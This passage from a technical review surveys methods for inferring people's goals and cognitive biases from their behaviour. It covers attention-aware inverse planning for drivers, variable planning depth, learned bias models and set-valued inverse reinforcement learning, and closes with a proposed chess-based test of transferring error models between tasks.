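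Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When it observes a new action, it extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the action. It drops poor hypotheses, but sometimes brings back a discarded goal or replans from the point where a hypothesis went wrong. Working out a full plan for every goal in advance would take much longer. They report that it inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning across a range of planning puzzles, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

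### When a driver ignores the ice

People can also plan well but leave something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver notices some set of objects $C$ and drives perfectly as if nothing else were there. The probability of noticing that set is proportional to

$$e^{V(C) - |C| + H(C)},$$

where $V(C)$ is how well the resulting drive goes on the real road, $|C|$ is the number of objects, and $H(C)$ is the driver's bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. A driver from a warm region might have a bias to ignore ice.

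The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and estimated each driver's biases from 125 drives. The estimates were accurate for the biases about ice and cones, but less accurate for the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car deducts 100 points and ends the drive, so even drivers with a strong bias to ignore parked cars usually notice the ones that matter, and the bias seldom shows in their driving.

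They then tried to explain one ice-ignoring driver's behaviour without assuming any limit on attention. They kept the true rewards and added a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, then fitted the bonuses together with the driver's randomness and discount rate. The real driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed mainly one of them, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the destination.

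This shows that a plausible set of rewards can fail to imitate a limit on attention. It doesn't show that every reward function would fail, because the fit allowed only two bonuses. In the form of the Boltzmann model that Rawat and Rust describe, with its noise scale set to 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of a situation is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}.$$

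If a policy $\pi$ gives every action nonzero probability and the reward is $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the value is zero everywhere, because the probabilities add up to one, and the model predicts exactly $\pi$. A flexible enough reward function can therefore always match how often a driver takes each action in each situation, but this one only restates the behaviour.

Banerjee and colleagues also estimated biases in a simulator with road scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, using 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers. The other cars followed recordings of real people's driving, but a program drove the car under study. In all these bias-recovery tests, the observer already knew the driver's true reward. The method therefore estimates how someone errs when their goal is known, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring goals and biases together to future work.

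### Letting foresight vary

How far ahead people plan can change from moment to moment. A pedestrian may think several steps ahead on an empty pavement but only one or two when a car approaches. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, estimate this variation from recordings of real people.

The method trains several policies that share one reward function but add up the reward over different numbers of steps. Each policy uses its own learned estimate of the reward from later steps. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the participants' behaviour from the policies', and the reward comes from what it learns. The policies then train to earn more of this reward, which makes them harder to distinguish from people.

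Once training ends, the researchers freeze the policies and fit one more network, which decides how much weight each number of steps $h$ gets in each situation:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s).$$

The method first learns a reward, then weights short-sighted and far-sighted policies to make the participants' recorded actions as probable as possible. The resulting mixture is its estimate of foresight, which therefore depends on the learned reward. Estimating the reward and the weights together gave worse predictions.

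The data came from 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each model's top choice matched, in traffic situations kept out of training:

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
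| Mixture of depths, varying by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural clone | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary by situation added 3.0 points for crossing and 4.3 for the highway. The rest of the improvement over the standard method came from limiting foresight and mixing depths at all. A behavioural clone still predicted best in both tasks, as expected, since it is trained only to predict actions and doesn't have to explain them by a reward.

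The new planner changed the predictions more than it changed the inferred goals. On average, the rewards inferred with it correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two training runs of the same method agreed only about as closely. This is reassuring if the standard rewards were roughly right, but it can't show that they were.

If the estimated depth measures something real about people, it should be related to their other traits. More anxious participants showed less variation in depth (a correlation of −0.30), but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well people did at the task. More impulsive participants had a lower shift in depth near a vehicle when crossing and a higher one on the highway. Kim and colleagues interpret both results as impulsive people exaggerating the usual adjustment for each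 task. However, the crossing result was not significant, and the highway shift was only weakly reproducible between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to put the same person under time pressure and see whether the estimated depth falls.

### Learning the bias from known goals

In every method so far, a researcher has to decide what kind of limit people have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a network could learn the kind of limit instead. Their network takes a map $w$ and a reward $r$ for each square, and plans approximately to produce a policy. Its weights, $\theta$, determine how it plans.

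If the person's rewards are known in some tasks, the method has two steps. It first adjusts the weights until the network acts as the person did in those tasks. Then it fixes the weights and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network again acts as the person did:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{\text{known}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w, r), \pi\big), \qquad \hat r = \arg\min_r \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w, r), \pi\big),$$

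where $f_\theta(w,r)$ is the network's policy, $\pi$ the person's, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are.

When no rewards are known, one method first trains a network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks. It then uses the network to make a first guess at the person's rewards, and adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together. This starting point assumes that people are close to rational.

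Twelve kinds of simulated agent provided the data. Some planned perfectly and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and each kind came in a version with random noise and one without. Every test used 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids. When some rewards were known, 7,000 of these trained the planner. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the best possible. The last two columns average the published results for the five biased agents of each type:

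| Planner used for inference | All 12 agents | Biased, no noise | Biased and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taught perfect planning | 67.0% | 86.4% | 55.1% |
| Network taught the Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Network taught on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Network started near perfect, then adjusted | 86.4% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| Exact calculation, close to perfect planning | 71.9% | 95.3% | 56.0% |

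On average, learning the bias from known rewards scored 9.8 points higher than assuming the Boltzmann model, and adjusting from a near-perfect start scored 6.7 points higher. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a neural planner's imprecision outweighs these gains. They base this on results with a perfectly rational agent, where the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the network taught on known rewards scored 86.9%. But that comparison favours the exact calculation, because its assumption is nearly correct for a rational agent. People are noisy, and with most of the noisy agents the exact calculation did much worse than the learned planners.

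Without the near-perfect start, adjusting weights and rewards together scored only 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the rational agent's moves on new maps better than the network trained on known rewards did (72.4% compared with 62.0%). The best predictor had learned almost nothing useful about what the agent wanted, as the impossibility results suggest can happen.

### Returning a set of goals

An observer who can't describe people's mistakes may still be able to say how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each person $k$ falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount $\epsilon_k$. (Kihyun Kim, the first author, is not the Jinil Kim of the foresight study.) If $J_r(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, they keep every $r$ that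 satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k.$$

In the invented position, players choose A, B and C 25%, 60% and 15% of the time and lose 0.111 on average compared with always playing A. Suppose an observer sees these choices but knows only that the average loss compared with always playing the best move is at most 0.111, and that the best and worst moves differ by 0.50. The second assumption is needed because rewards close to zero would otherwise satisfy any limit. C must then be the worst move, since the average loss would be at least 0.125 if A or B were the worst. This rules out a wish to lose. But A could be between 0.06 better and 0.144 worse than B, so the players may have misjudged A or may prefer B.

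We can now add stronger players who choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, and who lose at most 0.006. If B were better than A by $m$, they would lose $0.9m$, so $m$ can't exceed 0.007. This nearly settles the question if the stronger players want the same things as the weaker ones, but they might care more about winning and less about a comfortable game.

Each additional person can only shrink the set of candidate rewards, and nobody in the group needs to be close to perfect. Kim and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each agent knew only one. They picked a reward from the set and measured how far the best policy fell short under it. The shortfall was 0.389 with one agent and 0.043 with all 20. A standard method that assigns higher rewards to frequent behaviour improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most agents ignored any given shortcut.

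They also trained a language model on artificial demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. It preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for a model trained with the standard method.

The stated limits are the weak point. In the chess example, the figure of 0.111 came from an engine that had been given the aim of the game, and nobody has such an engine outside games. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually, but then the answer depends on where the observer stops. Even with correct limits, the set may contain many rewards, and a helper still has to choose one to act on.

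### People who are still learning

Some choices look like mistakes because the person hasn't yet found out what they like. Someone new to films may watch comedies and westerns for months before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use two idealised models of learning to prove what an observer can learn from such a person.

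In one model, the person's average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then find the best option by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite, but can't reliably learn how much worse the other options are. For example, if someone quickly stops watching westerns, their choices look the same whether they found the films slightly dull or unbearable.

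In the other model, the person's beliefs about their own tastes become accurate over time, but their choices keep following the Boltzmann model. They go on choosing worse options now and then, and the frequencies reveal the differences in value. If $N(a)$ is the number of times the person has chosen $a$, the observer estimates

$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{N(a)}{N(b)}.$$

Suppose a viewer values thrillers 1 more than westerns and $\beta$ is 1, so once experienced, the viewer chooses thrillers 73% of the time. If the viewer chose both genres equally often for the first 100 films, the estimated difference in value would be about 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. The error from early exploration shrinks, but few people watch 10,000 films. The observer also has to know $\beta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee on the largest error in the estimated values,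 but they only conjecture similar guarantees for their other measures, such as how much someone would lose by acting on the estimate.

### Carrying errors from games to other tasks

Researchers could apply Shah and colleagues' two-step method to chess records. The goal in chess is mostly known, so they could use the records to model how people err, then use that model to infer people's goals in tasks where those goals are unknown.

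The benefit and the danger both appear in a small calculation. Add a bias $b$ to the Boltzmann model, so that

$$\log \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \beta\,[V(B) - V(A)] + b.$$

In the invented position, the left side is $\log 2.4$, or about 0.88, and B is worse by 0.06. With $\beta = 10$, the bias towards B is about 1.48. Suppose the same people choose between two jobs, X and Y, and pick X in the same ratio of 2.4 to 1. If X appeals to them for the same mistaken reason as B, perhaps because it looks safer, the observer should subtract 1.48 and conclude that Y is better for them by 0.06. But if the bias exists only in chess, X is better by about 0.09, and an observer who subtracts 1.48 will recommend the wrong job.

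So the way people turn goals into actions has to stay the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues make this assumption for similar tasks and call it strong. They think people's biases probably differ between tasks, because people use rules of thumb specific to each one. A chess player's tendency to overlook backward bishop moves has no obvious counterpart in choosing a job. Limited foresight or impatience is more likely to carry over, since it can be described without mentioning the board.

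The players must also want what the observer assumes they want. Otherwise, the observer would treat a preference for quiet positions as an error and correct for it everywhere outside the game.

Ordinary chess records also cover only one goal, a gap that more such games won't fill. The planners in Shah and colleagues' experiment learned from thousands of tasks with different rewards, so they could learn how behaviour changes when the goal does. A network such as Maia-3 doesn't take a goal as input, so nobody can give it a new one to predict what a 1500-rated player would do. Chess variants could help, because a planner trained on several of them would see similar positions with different aims. In antichess, for instance, players try to lose all their pieces.

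The evidence on whether errors carry over from one task to another is mixed. Shah and colleagues' method transferred what it learned from some grids to others, but each simulated agent was designed to plan the same way everywhere. In their study of foresight on the road, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that measures from laboratory tasks are often unstable even when the same person repeats the task. They also cite studies in which people planned less deeply under time pressure and adjusted their depth to the demands of the task. A fixed planning depth measured in blitz chess would therefore be a poor guide to how someone plans a career.

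A rule for how people's foresight varies might transfer to new settings better than any fixed value for it. In chess and simple matrix games, people's errors depend heavily on how difficult the decision is. If difficulty had similar effects elsewhere, an observer could allow for more error in harder decisions. The observer would still need a measure of difficulty that works outside games. The opposite results for impulsive people in the two road tasks also show that even similar tasks can differ.

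### Hiding the objective of chess

Researchers could test the proposal on chess, because they can hide the goal from the observer and check the answer afterwards. The observer would receive human moves and the rules for moving pieces, but no results and nothing about what checkmate means. Researchers would have to cut each game off before its end, because the final positions would reveal the goal. They would learn the error model from another game or from chess variants, then use it to infer what the chess players wanted. To score the answer, they could train a program to pursue the inferred goal and count how often it won at ordinary chess.

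None of the studies described here runs this experiment. Shah and colleagues ran a test with the same structure, but used simulated agents on grids. Hong and colleagues came closer to running it with people. They inferred the position of a landing pad from how ten players flew a spacecraft, but their model of the players' errors came from the same game.

A basic test in chess, inferring from a player's moves whether they want to win or lose, would probably succeed, so it wouldn't prove much. In the endgame study, amateurs were about 15 times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. Suppose half the moves in each position are sound, and that sound moves and blunders would swap roles for a player who wanted to lose. Starting from even odds, an observer who knew the factor of 15 would typically find after ten moves that the player was about 20 billion times as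 likely to want to win as to lose. An observer who wrongly believed the factor was 2 would still favour winning by about 430 to 1, so the error model only has to assume that people usually do better than chance.

A harder version would hide a smaller goal. Researchers could pay some players a bonus for reaching quiet positions and ask the observer to work out its size. If these players chose B over A by 4 to 1, while unpaid players chose it by 2.4 to 1, the bonus would appear to be worth

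$$\frac{\log 4 - \log 2.4}{10} \approx 0.05$$

of a game. Because the researchers set the payment, they could check whether this was right. It would be too high if the paid players, with quiet positions on their minds, spent less time looking for the difficult follow-up that makes A best. Their bias towards B would then have grown along with their reasons for choosing it, and the observer would count both as part of the bonus.
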